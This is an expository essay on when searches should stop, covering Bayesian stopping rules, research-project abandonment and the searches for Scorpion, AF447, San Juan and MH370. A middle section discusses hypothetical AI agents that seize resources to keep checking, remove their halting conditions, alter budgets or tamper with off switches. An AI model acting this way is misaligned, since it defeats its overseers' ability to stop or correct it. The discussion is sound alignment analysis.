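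With dummies, the stopping time depends on how many times the searcher has detected them. In the gamma example with p = 0.5 and one dummy, the posterior cannot fall below 20% until the searcher detects the dummy, however long the search lasts. This minimum drops to 11% after one detection, 6% after two and 3% after three. A searcher who wants a posterior of 5% must therefore detect the dummy at least three times before stopping.

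Dummies can shorten the search considerably when the searcher knows little about the sensor and strongly wants to avoid missing the target. In one of Tatsuno and Kisi's examples, the target is present with probability 0.5 and the searcher insists on a 49.93% chance of finding it. The search takes 13.3 units of time on average without dummies and 4.3 with them. If the searcher accepts a 43.57% chance, the averages are 1.22 and 1.16. Kishi and Tatsuno found that dummies gained almost nothing when the standard deviation of the searcher's estimate of the sensor was only 20% of its mean, and that adding more of them helped only slightly.

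When the searcher stops by comparing value with cost, detecting a dummy has two opposing effects. It makes further searching more productive, because the sensor is better than the searcher feared, but it also makes the target more likely to be absent. If the first effect is stronger, a search that was no longer worthwhile can become worthwhile again. Tatsuno and Kisi proved that looking one step ahead is optimal, but only under a condition that ensures each detection brings the stopping time closer.

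### The computed detection probability and the true one

Like the sensor, the prior can be wrong. Search planners usually choose the plan that gives the highest probability of having found the target at every moment, given their prior for where it is. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, points out that this computed probability is an average over all the places the target might be. The true detection probability depends only on the sensor and on how much effort the plan puts into the target's actual location.

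An example in Hong (2026), *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, has two places, A and B. The target is in A, but the planner gives that a probability of only 2/3. Spending y units of effort in the right place finds the target with probability 1 − e^(−y). The table compares the planner's best plan for 4 units of effort with one that puts more of that effort into A. The last column shows what would happen if the target were in B.

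| Effort in A and B | Computed probability | True probability if the target is in A | True probability if it is in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35 and 1.65 | 87.2% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| 2.69 and 1.31 | 86.5% | 93.2% | 72.9% |

The planner rates the second plan slightly lower, but that plan is better if the target is in A. Hong proves that this is typical. Under mild conditions, for any prior there is another prior whose best plan has a higher true detection probability. In the later paper, Hong shows that no usable method can maximize the true probability, because the plan that does so puts all its effort where the target is, which requires already knowing the target's location.

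For a target somewhere on the planner's map, this matters little to the decision to stop. The second plan does better only because it favored the right place more heavily, and Hong says that the result is no reason to give up the usual method. If the planner in the example stops when the computed probability reaches 95%, the true probability is 96% for a target in A and 92.5% for one in B. Hong proves that the computed and true probabilities both tend to 1 as the search continues, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero.

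That proof needs two conditions, and both can fail in practice. First, the prior must give some weight to the target's true location. If the target lies outside the mapped area, as Hong says happened with the initial model for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, the true detection probability stays at zero while the computed one climbs towards 1. Second, the sensor must be certain to detect the target given enough effort. Hong's counterexample is a detection probability of k(1 − e^(−y)) after effort y, with k below 1. This is equivalent to a sensor that has a 1 − k chance of never detecting the target, however long the search lasts.

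A searcher whose map leaves out the target's location will therefore reach the Coast Guard manual's 99% on schedule, with no chance of having found the target. Planners of the search for Air France Flight 447 had a related problem, because the aircraft's beacons were silent and listening for them could not locate it. A searcher can reserve some probability for the target being off the map and some for it being invisible to the sensor. Both affect the stopping calculation in the same way, but the first calls for a wider search and the second for a new instrument.

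### Declaring the target missing

A different standard needs no prior. In *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop*, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2014) consider a searcher who must finish by either naming which of M locations holds the target or declaring it missing. The searcher wants the probability of a wrong answer to be small wherever the target is, and also if it is missing. Readings at the target's location follow one probability distribution, and readings everywhere else follow another. The two distributions overlap, so false alarms are possible. The searcher knows the distribution for noise but not the one for the target.

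In this scheme, the searcher tests one location at a time, taking readings until they differ enough from noise to count as a "yes" or until it has taken a set number, which counts as a "no". It keeps a tally of yeses minus noes for each location. It mostly retests the location with the highest positive tally, and rotates through all of them if none is positive. When one location's tally exceeds zero and every other tally by a set margin, the searcher reports that the target is there. When the noes outnumber the yeses by that margin at every location, it declares the target missing. A larger margin and longer tests make errors rarer.

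Nitinawarat and Veeravalli measure the evidence in a look by its *relative entropy*, D, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable a reading is under the true explanation than under the alternative. If the searcher knows how probable each reading is at the target and elsewhere, reducing the error probability to a small ε takes about ln(1/ε)/D looks when the target is there. When it is missing, the searcher has to clear all M locations, which takes about M × ln(1/ε)/D′ looks, where D′ is the average evidence against the target from a reading of noise. Suppose there are ten locations, and a look gives a signal 40% of the time at the target and 10% of the time elsewhere. For an error probability of one in a thousand, these formulas, which become exact only as ε approaches zero, give about 22 looks to find the target and 305 to declare it missing.

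Their main result is that, when error probabilities are very small, a searcher who doesn't know what the target looks like can find it about as quickly as one who does. This guarantee doesn't extend to declaring the target missing, so knowing what it looks like is useful mainly for concluding that it isn't there.

This standard does not depend on the target's value. In the single-place example with a working sensor, 13 failures bring the chance of having missed a target that is there below 1%, whether the target is a ring or a child. A searcher who weighs the target's value against the resources needed to keep looking would search longer for the child. It would also repeat the inverse fallacy to treat the low error probability as the chance that the target is there. Someone who began 99.9% sure that it was there should still be 91% sure after those 13 failures.

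A searcher who uses no prior cannot get it wrong, but the scheme still depends on the sensor. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli assume that readings at the target differ at least slightly from noise, which rules out a blind sensor. With u = 0.2, no number of looks can bring the chance of missing a target below 20%, so a searcher who takes this into account can never meet a 1% standard. One who assumes that the sensor works will declare the target absent after 13 failures, when the probability that it is there is 65%. The searcher who compares value with cost stops after 11 and does not have to declare whether the target is there.

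## Arguments that a search should never end

When every look has a fixed cost and the target may be out of reach, the rules described so far always end the search eventually. Ross's searcher can go on forever, but only when the target is certain to be within reach. Two other arguments for endless searching do not depend on that certainty. One comes from the economics of research, and the other concerns what an AI agent would do if it cared only about succeeding.

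### A search that shrinks but never stops

Benkert and Letina use malaria as an example. In 1880 Alphonse Laveran discovered that a parasite causes the disease, but nobody knew how it passed between people. Researchers could look for the parasite in soil, water or living hosts, and an experiment on mosquitoes could vary the species, the time since feeding and the part dissected. Dissections cost much more than soil samples. It took until 1897 for an experimenter to show that mosquitoes spread the disease.

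In Benkert and Letina's model, a researcher faces a continuous range of projects, numbered from 0 to 1 in order of increasing cost. The cost c(j) of project j rises smoothly and without limit as j approaches 1. With probability p, exactly one project will succeed, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Otherwise they all fail. In each period the researcher tries as many projects as they like, pays for them, and learns for certain whether one of them works. A success is worth R, and later costs and rewards count for less than earlier ones.

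The model has the same structure as the desk with eight drawers. After a share s of the projects has failed, the chance that at least one project will succeed is lower, but each remaining project's chance is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − sp).

The proof that the search never stops starts by ruling out some plans. The researcher should always try cheaper projects before more expensive ones, because the reverse order has the same chance of success but raises the cost or brings it forward. Pausing is also a mistake, since a plan worth resuming later is worth more if resumed now. That leaves never starting, stopping for good after some period, and continuing until something succeeds.

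Suppose there is a last period, in which the researcher goes from having tried a share a of the projects to having tried a larger share b. With no later period to consider, they should keep adding projects until the most expensive one only just pays for itself, which means that

pR / (1 − ap) = c(b)

If every project tried so far fails, the expected return on the next one rises to pR/(1 − bp), because b is larger than a. The next project costs almost the same as the last one tried, so it is now worth trying, and stopping was wrong. The researcher cannot avoid this by trying everything, because the costs rise without limit. A search that starts therefore continues until it succeeds, which may never happen. It should start whenever pR is higher than c(0), the cost of the cheapest project.

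For example, let p be 0.5, R be 100 and c(j) be 10/(1 − j). Trying the cheapest 1% of projects then costs about 0.1, and trying the 1% around the 90% mark costs about 1. The table is for a researcher who plans one period at a time.

| Period | Share of projects tried by the end | Chance of success in the period | Cost | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 16.09 | 23.91 |
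| 2 | 88% | 6.7% | 5.11 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 0.71% | 0.69 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 88.88% | 0.072% | 0.072 | 0.0003 |

Each period's batch is a tenth of the size of the one before, so the share of projects tried approaches 8/9 but never reaches it. A researcher who plans further ahead spreads the work over more periods and approaches the same limit. As projects fail, the chance that at least one remaining project will succeed falls from 50% towards 10%. The chance that the search goes on forever is 5/9.

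The researcher can rationally keep searching for a prize of fixed value because they spend less and less over time. Benkert and Letina explain that the intensity of the search tends to zero, so it can last forever even though the cost of the next project keeps rising. Continuing the search forever adds very little value. In the example, everything after the third period adds less than a thousandth of one per cent to the value of the search.

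### Which assumptions matter

Any fixed cost per period of active search, however small, overturns the result. The batches together can't exceed the whole range of projects, so in an endless search their size must shrink towards zero, and so must the chance of success in each period. Eventually that chance times R falls below the fixed cost and stays there. Every later period then loses money, so the researcher does better to stop. In the example, a researcher who plans one period at a time would stop after two periods if the fixed cost were 1, after three if it were 0.01, and after four if it were 0.0001.

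Real research has expenses such as rent and salaries, and reading the results takes time. Projects also have a minimum size. If the smallest possible experiment covers a thousandth of the range, there are at most a thousand experiments to do.

The result also depends on when the researcher learns of a failure. If the results in the example came in one at a time, the researcher would try the projects in order of cost and stop at 8/9, where the next one would not be worthwhile. The search goes on forever only because the results arrive in batches, and each failed batch justifies a slightly more expensive one.

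Because the model assumes that at most one project can succeed, each failure raises the chance that each remaining project will. Benkert and Letina contrast this with Martin Weitzman's model of a searcher opening boxes, in which the contents of one box reveal nothing about the others, so the searcher stops once no unopened box is promising enough. They also contrast it with *bandit* models, named after slot machines, in which a researcher repeatedly invests in a single project that may be good or bad. Each failure makes the project look worse, and the researcher gives up in finite time, like the searcher with only one place to look.

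Failures can also be evidence that untried projects will fail. Suppose a field of research is equally likely to be fertile or barren. Each project independently has a 10% chance of success if the field is fertile, and none will work if it is barren. After ten failures, the chance that the field is fertile has fallen from 50% to 26%, and the chance that the next project will succeed has fallen from 5% to 2.6%. Each failure gives a researcher in such a field less reason to continue. Anyone using Benkert and Letina's argument would first need to know whether their problem is more like this field or the desk.

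### The alarm clock

Their model also gives the researcher nothing else worth doing, since stopping is worth zero. McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler (2018), in *When to Abandon a Research Project and Search for a New One*, study a firm that can abandon an uncertain project and look for another. They find that the firm should give up sooner if new projects turn up faster or good projects finish faster. It should wait longer if the project was more promising at the start, or if hopeless projects tend to fail visibly, because a project that has not yet failed is then more likely to be good.

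*When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, the three researchers' summary in INSEAD Knowledge, adds that the best time to stop hardly depends on the probability of success as long as it is below about 50%. As a simplified example, suppose that a firm takes a year on average to find a new project, that a good project takes a year on average to complete, and that each event is as likely to happen at one moment as at any other. To complete as many projects as possible in the long run, the firm should drop an unfinished project after 1.2 years if 10% of projects are good, and after 1.5 years if half of them are. These times are close because a low success rate makes replacements less attractive as well as the current project. The speed of finding replacements matters more. If the firm finds them five times as fast, the 1.2 years falls to 0.6.

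McCardle and colleagues observe that searches often last longer than seems optimal, and suggest setting an "alarm clock" to end them. Benkert and Letina reply that this may be short-sighted, because a researcher who has learned from failures and is searching less intensively may look to an outsider like one who refuses to admit defeat. Benkert and Letina advise funders to be cautious about telling researchers to abandon a project, and to track how much effort goes into it as well as whether it is still running.

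The advice never to stop searching makes sense when the search takes very little effort and can continue alongside other work, as when a historian looks for a lost letter whenever a new archive opens. When a search occupies a whole team or ship, each period of searching gives up a fixed amount of value that the team or ship could have produced elsewhere, so the search should end at some point. Even in the model behind the advice, setting a deadline loses little if the deadline is late enough.

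### Goals that are never certainly achieved

The other argument concerns an agent that wants only to maximize its probability of success, so its cost per look, c, is zero. The rule to continue while αp_nR > c then never ends the search, because the posterior p_n never reaches zero. The agent would also want more equipment, computing power or helpers if they raised the chance of success at all.

Even finding the target might not end the search, because the agent could still be wrong about having found it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could use spare resources to test repeatedly whether they meet the specification, and keep acquiring resources for further tests, so even a goal with an upper limit can create an unlimited demand for resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raises the number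 to a million and points out that the agent could never entirely rule out having hallucinated making them.

Checking finished work is a search for a defect that may not be there. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the paperclips are defective, and each independent test has a 90% chance of detecting a defect if there is one. The chance of a defect falls to about 0.1% after one clean test, 0.01% after two and 0.001% after three. If finding a defect gains the agent 100 units of utility and each test loses it 0.01, the agent should stop after two clean tests, but if testing loses it nothing, it should never stop.

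Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used another example in a 2017 talk, transcribed in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, a rule Eliezer Yudkowsky had used in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Even though this rule gives no extra credit for more water or a second cauldron, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare can still raise its expected score. For example, it could fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

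The scoring rule also leaves out most of what Mickey cares about, such as not flooding the workshop and not killing anyone. These two faults make each other worse. The broom would have little reason to do anything extreme if it stopped at 99.9%, and it would not keep pouring if it took full account of the flood.

Bostrom's argument that the agent would keep testing explicitly assumes that testing has no relevant downside for the agent and that no other action has a higher expected value. Most people have other goals, which is one reason they don't spend their lives rechecking their work. Even an agent with a single goal could have a reason to stop if that goal were to make a million paperclips every year, because seizing resources for another recount might provoke resistance and endanger next year's production. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the more general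 claim that power is useful for so many goals that we should expect AI systems to seek it.

The argument isn't evidence that any existing AI agent works this way. An agent that uses too many resources on a search may be maximizing the probability of success, or it may have lost track of what it has already tried.

### Ways to limit the effort

In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares defines a task as a goal bounded in space, time, how far it can be fulfilled and how much effort that takes. The difficulty is turning "don't try too hard" into something a program can follow.

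A *cost term* subtracts a penalty from the agent's score for each look, which restores the ordinary stopping rule. The penalty need not be exact, since the limit on looks usually changes only slowly as the penalty changes. But it must cover everything that matters. If it covers computing time but not flooding the workshop, the agent will eventually stop looking but may flood the workshop first. The penalty must also apply to looks by other programs that the agent starts, or the agent can avoid it by delegating.

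*Satisficing* means accepting a result that is good enough, for example by stopping once the probability of success reaches 99%. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the objection that the agent could never be certain it had reached 99%, so it would have to check its own certainty, then check that check, and so on. The post answers that the agent only needs to be 99% certain and doesn't need to know that it is. A program that compares a stored probability with 0.99 and halts when the number is higher makes no further check.

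This answers the objection for a simple program that halts on a condition. Commenters on the post point out that it may not hold for an agent that can rewrite its own code. If the agent still wants to maximize the probability of success, the halting condition is an obstacle it has a reason to remove. If its goal is instead to have a stored probability above 99%, it could achieve that by changing the number. Even an agent that wants only to reach 99% may have a reason to turn itself into a maximizer while the probability is below that threshold, since that could be the surest way to reach it.

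A threshold can also be unreachable, as it was for the searcher whose sensor might be blind. If such an agent were told to search until it was 95% sure that the target was absent, it would search forever, even though it was satisficing and its program had no fault. An agent with a certainty threshold therefore also needs a limit on effort.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI, ranks plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, rather than choosing the best. The plans come from a range with known frequencies, such as how often people would follow each plan in the same situation. With q = 10%, no plan can become more than ten times as common as it was among people. If one person in a million would flood the workshop to make sure the cauldron is full, the chance that the quantilizer does so is at most 1 in 100,000.

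Suppose a quantilizer ranks searches only by their chance of success, and longer searches always have a better chance. It then picks at random from the longest tenth of human searches, so it is no more persistent than some people. This protection weakens if it chooses again before every look. Each choice can make the risky option ten times as likely, so over ten choices a sequence of risky options could become up to ten billion times as likely as among people. Choosing the length of the whole search at once is safer.

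A *fixed budget* is simpler. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggests asking for 32 paperclips with as much confidence as a given amount of resources allows. A budget ends the search even if the agent's probabilities are wrong. As in the single-place example, a rough limit can do almost as well as the best one. But an agent that values only certainty will use the whole budget whenever it can, wasting effort on easy tasks, because the budget, unlike the cost term, gives it no reason to finish early.

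A deadline can also give an agent a reason to stop, if it sets a fixed time. An agent that must deliver milk within ten minutes can do nothing more for its goal once the ten minutes are up. If it must instead deliver the milk as soon as possible, it could deliver it and then keep checking that it had.

Budgets and deadlines work only if the agent cannot change them, and an agent that wants only to succeed has a reason to try to change them. The same problem arises when an operator tries to end a search by switching the agent off. Soares considered giving the broom in his example a bonus that would make being switched off exactly as good as carrying on. The broom would then have no reason to tamper with the off switch, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working either, and would accept an update that removed it. In 2017 Soares knew of no method that let an operator switch the broom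 off, gave the broom no reason to interfere, and gave it a reason to keep the switch working. If a harness counts how many times an agent looks and cuts off its tools at the limit, the limit doesn't depend on what the agent wants, as long as the agent cannot get around the harness.

### When a run takes too long

Both arguments for endless searching assume that continuing is at least slightly useful, but continuing is sometimes worse than starting again, even when the target is certainly there.

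*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) studies agents that can check whether an answer is right, for example by running a program against a set of tests. An agent's attempts at the same problem vary in length because the language model chooses its steps partly at random. Most attempts may be short while a few go wrong and run for an extremely long time. Such a distribution of run times is *heavy-tailed*, and its average can be infinite even if every attempt eventually finishes.

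Suppose that 90% of runs finish in 10 steps, 5% in 20, 2.5% in 40, and so on, with the length doubling each time the probability halves. The 20-step runs add 0.05 × 20 = 1 step to the average length, and so does each longer group. Because the groups continue forever, the average is infinite, even though 90% of runs take only 10 steps.

An agent that has worked for 10 steps without finishing should start afresh, because the current run has a 50% chance of finishing in the next 10 steps, while a new one has a 90% chance. In general, if a run has probability F(t) of finishing within t steps, restarting whenever a run reaches t steps without finishing takes at most t/F(t) steps on average. Here, restarting after 10 steps takes an average of at most 10/0.9, or about 11 steps, while the average without restarts is infinite.

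The best cut-off depends on the distribution of run times, which the agent may not know. If every successful run needs at least 100 steps, an agent that restarts after 50 will never succeed. A schedule named after the computer scientist Michael Luby avoids this problem by mixing many short runs with a few long ones, with lengths in the proportions 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Achille and Soatto note that such schedules take longer than the best fixed cut-off by only a factor that grows with the logarithm of the time needed. They also describe keeping several attempts open and gradually giving each more time, as a mathematician might set aside a promising proof that is taking too long, try another approach and return to the first later.

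Restarting helps only if a new run has a real chance of going differently. If the model lacks a fact it needs, every run will fail for the same reason. And if the problem may have no solution, the agent still has to decide when to give up, since it could keep restarting forever.

We can settle that with the stopping rule for a single place by treating each run as one look. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a solution exists, each ten-step run reduces utility by 2, and finding a solution adds 100. A run finds a solution 90% of the time if there is one, so the agent should give up after three failed runs. It would then take at most 30 steps, whereas an agent that continued its first run until it found a solution would never stop if none existed.

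## Case histories of lost submarines and aircraft

A submarine or airliner that never arrives must have come down somewhere. Searchers are unsure only whether the wreck lies in the area they are covering and whether their equipment would detect it there. They usually begin with a *prior map*, which divides the sea floor into cells and gives each one a probability of containing the wreck. They update the map after each failed search.

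### USS Scorpion

The U.S. Navy expected the nuclear submarine Scorpion back in Norfolk, Virginia, on 27 May 1968. When it did not arrive, as many as 55 ships and 35 aircraft searched for it. On 5 June the Navy declared the submarine and the 99 people aboard "presumed lost", but kept searching for the wreck, which held a reactor and two nuclear weapons and might explain the accident.

Nobody knew what had happened, and different accidents would have left the submarine in different places. A group under John Craven, the chief scientist of the Navy's Special Projects Division, wrote nine scenarios and asked experts how credible each one was. For each scenario, the group simulated many possible voyages, varying unknowns such as course and speed, and recorded where the wreck would have ended up. The prior map was the average of the nine results, weighted by the experts' answers. For example,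 if there were only two scenarios, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and a cell had a 4% chance under the first and a 1% chance under the second, the map would give it 3.1%. The planners could therefore start searching before agreeing on the cause.

The research ship Mizar, towing a sled with cameras, found the wreck at the end of October, about 400 nautical miles southwest of the Azores and 9,800 feet down. It lay a few hundred yards from the most probable cell on the map. Craven received much of the credit, but the planners also had strong acoustic evidence. Gordon Hamilton, an acoustics expert, had set up a listening station in the Canary Islands that recorded the hull imploding, and he used the recording to define a small search area. Because of this, the map's peak might have been in much the same place even if the experts had weighted the scenarios quite differently, so the find supports their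 judgement less than the short distance suggests.

The recording also helps explain why months of failure were no reason to stop. It was good evidence that the wreck was within reach, so a failed search was more likely to mean that the equipment had passed over the wreck without detecting it or had not yet searched the right place.

### Air France Flight 447

Henry Richardson and Lawrence Stone described the Scorpion method in 1971, and Stone used it again four decades later in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, led the underwater search, and after each failure it chose to continue with a different method or in a different place.

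| Unsuccessful search | Method and place | Detection probability that Stone and colleagues assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 June 2009 | Aircraft and ships looked for floating debris | Zero with probability 0.7, otherwise calculated from each flight's height, speed and distance |
| June–July 2009 | Two ships listened for the beacons on the flight recorders for 31 days | 77% within 1,730 metres of a ship's track |
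| August 2009 | Sonar south of the last known position | 90% in the area covered |
| April–May 2010 | Sonar to the north and west, then further south and west | 90% in the areas covered |

On 6 June, searchers found the first debris and bodies, which had drifted for almost six days. Oceanographers later used estimates of the currents to work backwards from the debris, and dropped the paths they considered outliers. They recommended searching a rectangle they called a 95% confidence zone. The BEA started there in 2010 and found nothing. When Stone and colleagues ran their own calculation using the bodies, uncertainty about the currents spread the possible crash sites far beyond the 40-mile circle, so 95% confidence in one rectangle was hard to justify.

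In July 2010, the BEA asked Stone and colleagues for a new map. Their prior was a mixture of three maps. The first, weighted 35%, treated every point in the circle as equally likely. The second, also weighted 35%, was based on nine earlier accidents in which a crew lost control at cruising height, all of which ended within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The third, weighted 30%, was the drift calculation. They later decided it would have been better to use the drift evidence to reweight every point on the other two maps. A mixture treats the drift calculation as an alternative to the other accounts of the crash, but the bodies must have drifted from the crash site whatever the cause.

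The beacons were the main difficulty. Stone and colleagues estimated an 80% chance that each beacon had survived the crash. A weighted average of the cases where the two failed independently and together gave a 77% chance that a passing ship would detect at least one. A silent pass therefore multiplied the weight on the place searched by 0.23. These estimates implied a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, rising to about 70% (0.16/0.23) if a ship had passed the wreck and heard nothing.

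The analysts multiplied a location's weight by 0.23 for every track that came within range, so where two tracks crossed, the weight fell to about 5% of its earlier value. But dead beacons would stay silent no matter how many ships passed. Allowing for this, the same estimates give a figure of about 17%.

Stone and colleagues had enough doubts to draw a second map, which assumed that both beacons had failed and so ignored the listening search. That map gave a high probability to the wreck's actual location. The BEA began its 2011 search near the centre of the circle and found the wreck on 3 April, after one week, about 14,000 feet down. It later recovered a beacon, which gave no signal when connected to a fully charged battery. The ships had covered the right place in 2009 and heard nothing, probably because the beacons weren't transmitting.

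Stone and colleagues conclude that not using a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. That is possible, but a Bayesian planner who trusted the beacons in 2010 would also have steered away from the wreck's location. Having two maps also made it more likely that one would look accurate afterwards. They suggest a better method, which is to calculate the probabilities of beacon failure and of each location together. That would have produced a single map that the analysts would have had to commit to before the search.

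Analysts also have less reason to publish a map that didn't help find the wreck, so published cases like this one make the methods look more reliable than they are.

### ARA San Juan

The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic on 15 November 2017 with 44 people aboard. On 30 November the Argentine Navy ended the rescue phase, saying that the crew had been missing for more than twice as long as they could have survived. The search for the wreck continued. The main clue to its location was a sound like an explosion, recorded a few hours after the submarine's last message by the network of underwater microphones used to detect nuclear tests.

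In 2018 Argentina signed a contract with Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, which agreed to search for the submarine at its own expense. The company would receive $7.5 million if it found the submarine and nothing otherwise. It found the wreck that November, after about two months, at a depth of about 900 metres.

The Navy was right to stop the rescue search and continue looking for the wreck. Once nobody could still be alive, the value of a rescue, R, fell to zero, whatever the chance of locating the submarine. The value of finding the wreck hardly changed, because it might still explain the loss and give the families an answer. Finding the submarine a year later could bring only those benefits, so it does not show that the Navy gave up on a rescue too soon.

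### Malaysia Airlines Flight 370

Flight 370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard. Its systems stopped reporting its position within 38 minutes. Radar tracked it as far as the northern tip of Sumatra, and for the last six hours the only trace was a few automatic exchanges with a communications satellite. The timing of each signal showed how far the plane was from the satellite, which placed it on an arc on the Earth's surface. The last signals came from the "seventh arc", which runs through the southern Indian Ocean.

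The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search and describes it in *The Operational Search for MH370* (ATSB, 2017). To work out where on the arc to look, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group simulated possible flights and weighted each by how well it matched the signals. The group tested the method on earlier flights by the same aircraft. On its November 2015 map, the plane was ten times as likely to have crossed the arc near 38° south as near 36° south. The ATSB then added an estimate of how far from the arc the plane could have come down.

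The governments of Malaysia, Australia and China began with a search area of 60,000 square kilometres and doubled it to 120,000 in April 2015, seven times the size of the circle for Flight 447. Planners chose the last parts so that the whole area would cover between 85% and 90% of the probability along the arc. Ships towed sonar close to the sea floor in water up to 6,000 metres deep, as far as 2,800 kilometres from the Australian coast. The underwater search cost A$198 million, of which Malaysia contributed 58%, Australia 32% and China 10%. Analysts marked 661 objects or features in the sonar images and checked the 82 most promising, but found only four shipwrecks and not the plane.

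Every sonar in the ATSB's search had to find five objects on a test range before its ship left for the search area. Based on earlier crashes, the ATSB expected the debris to cover at least 100 by 100 metres and probably more than 200 by 200. To estimate its detection probability, it mapped every patch of sea floor measuring at least 100 by 100 metres where the sonar might have missed the wreck. It assigned a probability of zero to patches without usable data, such as those behind a ridge. Rough ground, such as boulder fields, got an average of 70%, and everywhere else got more than 95%. The towed sonar left gaps in about 2% of the area, and an underwater robot went back to fill many of them.

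#### What the failure implied

In January 2017 the head of the ATSB was confident that the plane was not in the area searched, according to Fortune's *Australia Says It's Not Ruling Out a Future Search* (2017). But the 95% figure is the probability that the search would detect the plane if it was there, so the chance that it was there after all also depends on how likely that was before the search. If the area had an 85% chance of containing the plane beforehand and the detection probability was 95%, there was a 4.25% chance that the plane was there and the sonar missed it, and a 15% chance that it was elsewhere. After the search failed, there would still be a 22% chance that the plane was in the area (4.25/19.25). That chance falls to 5% with a detection probability of 99%, and rises to 36% with the 90% limit that Stone and colleagues set for their own sensors.

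Floating debris gave searchers another reason to look elsewhere. From July 2015, people found pieces of MH370 on islands in the western Indian Ocean and on the coast of Africa, but none in Australia. Oceanographers built replicas of a piece of the wing, set them adrift to see how wind and waves moved them, and simulated where the debris could have started. The most likely starting point was a stretch of the arc just north of the area searched. David Griffin, who worked on the analysis, still did not rule out that the search had missed the plane. "It could have been where we were searching, absolutely", he told Gelineau (2016), in *MH370 officials*.

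#### The decision to suspend

The ministers of the three countries set their stopping rule in advance. On 22 July 2016, when ships had covered 113,400 square kilometres, they agreed to suspend the search at 120,000 unless credible new evidence identified a specific location. They wrote that the search would be "suspended, not ended", and that they would consider next steps if such evidence emerged later.

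New evidence emerged, but it did not point to a single spot. In November 2016 the ATSB brought together experts in satellite data, aircraft performance, sonar and ocean drift, whose conclusions are in its *MH370* (2016). The last satellite signals suggested that the plane was falling fast, and a recovered wing flap had probably been retracted, which made a controlled landing on the water unlikely. The wreck was therefore probably within 25 nautical miles of the arc, so the search could cover a much narrower strip. Together with the drift results, this left about 25,000 square kilometres to search, mostly north of the area already covered. The experts agreed that the remaining area should be searched, and said that doing so would exhaust the places worth searching on the evidence so far.

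Australia and Malaysia rejected the proposal as too imprecise. Darren Chester, the Australian transport minister, pointed out that the report did not give a specific location. On 17 January 2017 the three governments suspended the search. They said in a joint statement, printed in The Sun (Malaysia), that no new information had revealed "the specific location of the aircraft". Chester told reporters that cost had not been the deciding factor.

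This test is stricter than comparing the chance of success with the cost, because anyone who knew the specific location would hardly need to search. On the 2015 map, the original area had about a 0.7% chance of containing the plane for every 1,000 square kilometres (85% spread over 120,000). The new area needed an 18% chance of containing the plane to match that, and the experts considered it the most likely place left. As with the last drawers in the desk, it had become more likely to contain the plane as the other places turned out to be empty. Searching the new area would have cost roughly A$35 million at the average cost of the sonar work so far, about A$1,400 per square kilometre.

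The ministers could still have had good reasons to refuse. The search based on the experts' first map had found nothing, which was some evidence that their assumptions were wrong, and the new map shared many of those assumptions. Also, however many times planners update a map after failed searches, some place on it will always be the most probable, even when the chance of success there is small. If the governments had agreed to search wherever the experts considered most likely, they would never have had a reason to stop. Requiring a specific location prevents this, but it also excludes less precise evidence that could make another search worthwhile.

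After the underwater search for MH370 was suspended, analysts kept studying ocean drift, which was cheaper than searching. They also reexamined satellite pictures taken two weeks after the crash and found objects that might have been debris. In October 2017 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau wrote that it understood better than ever where the plane might be, but it still could not identify a specific location.

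#### The search of 2018

Malaysia resumed the search in January 2018 without the evidence that the ministers had demanded. It did so because Ocean Infinity offered to search on a "no find, no fee" basis, starting with the 25,000 square kilometres that the experts had recommended.

The company found nothing there and kept searching through two extensions of the original 90-day limit. By the end of May it had covered more than 112,000 square kilometres. According to Ocean Infinity's *Conclusion of current search for Malaysian Airlines flight MH370*, the earlier search had taken two and a half years to cover about the same area. The ATSB's *MH370 search overview* reports that the two searches together covered a strip more than 1,800 kilometres long and between 86 and 146 kilometres wide.

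The ministers' refusal in 2017 therefore probably did not stop them from finding the plane. Spending another A$35 million would most likely have found nothing, as Ocean Infinity's search did. But the ministers could not have known this when they refused, and it does not make their test a good one. A decision to stop can be wrong on the evidence and still turn out well, just as the Argentine Navy was right to stop even though a contractor later found the submarine.

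The first maps for both missing airliners were poor. The rectangle for Flight 447 was supposed to be 95% certain to contain the wreck, and the first area for Flight 370 had most of the probability along the arc. These two cases are weak evidence that such maps are usually this poor, because case histories of difficult stopping decisions come mostly from searches in which the first map or the equipment failed. When the first map is right, searchers often find the wreck within weeks and nobody has to decide whether to stop.

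#### The search since 2025

In 2025 Malaysia approved another search by Ocean Infinity, at a new site of 15,000 square kilometres. The company would receive $70 million only if it found the wreck. It searched from 25 to 28 March 2025 and again from 31 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. Michigan Public's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026) reports that it covered 7,571 square kilometres in those 28 days, with interruptions from bad weather.

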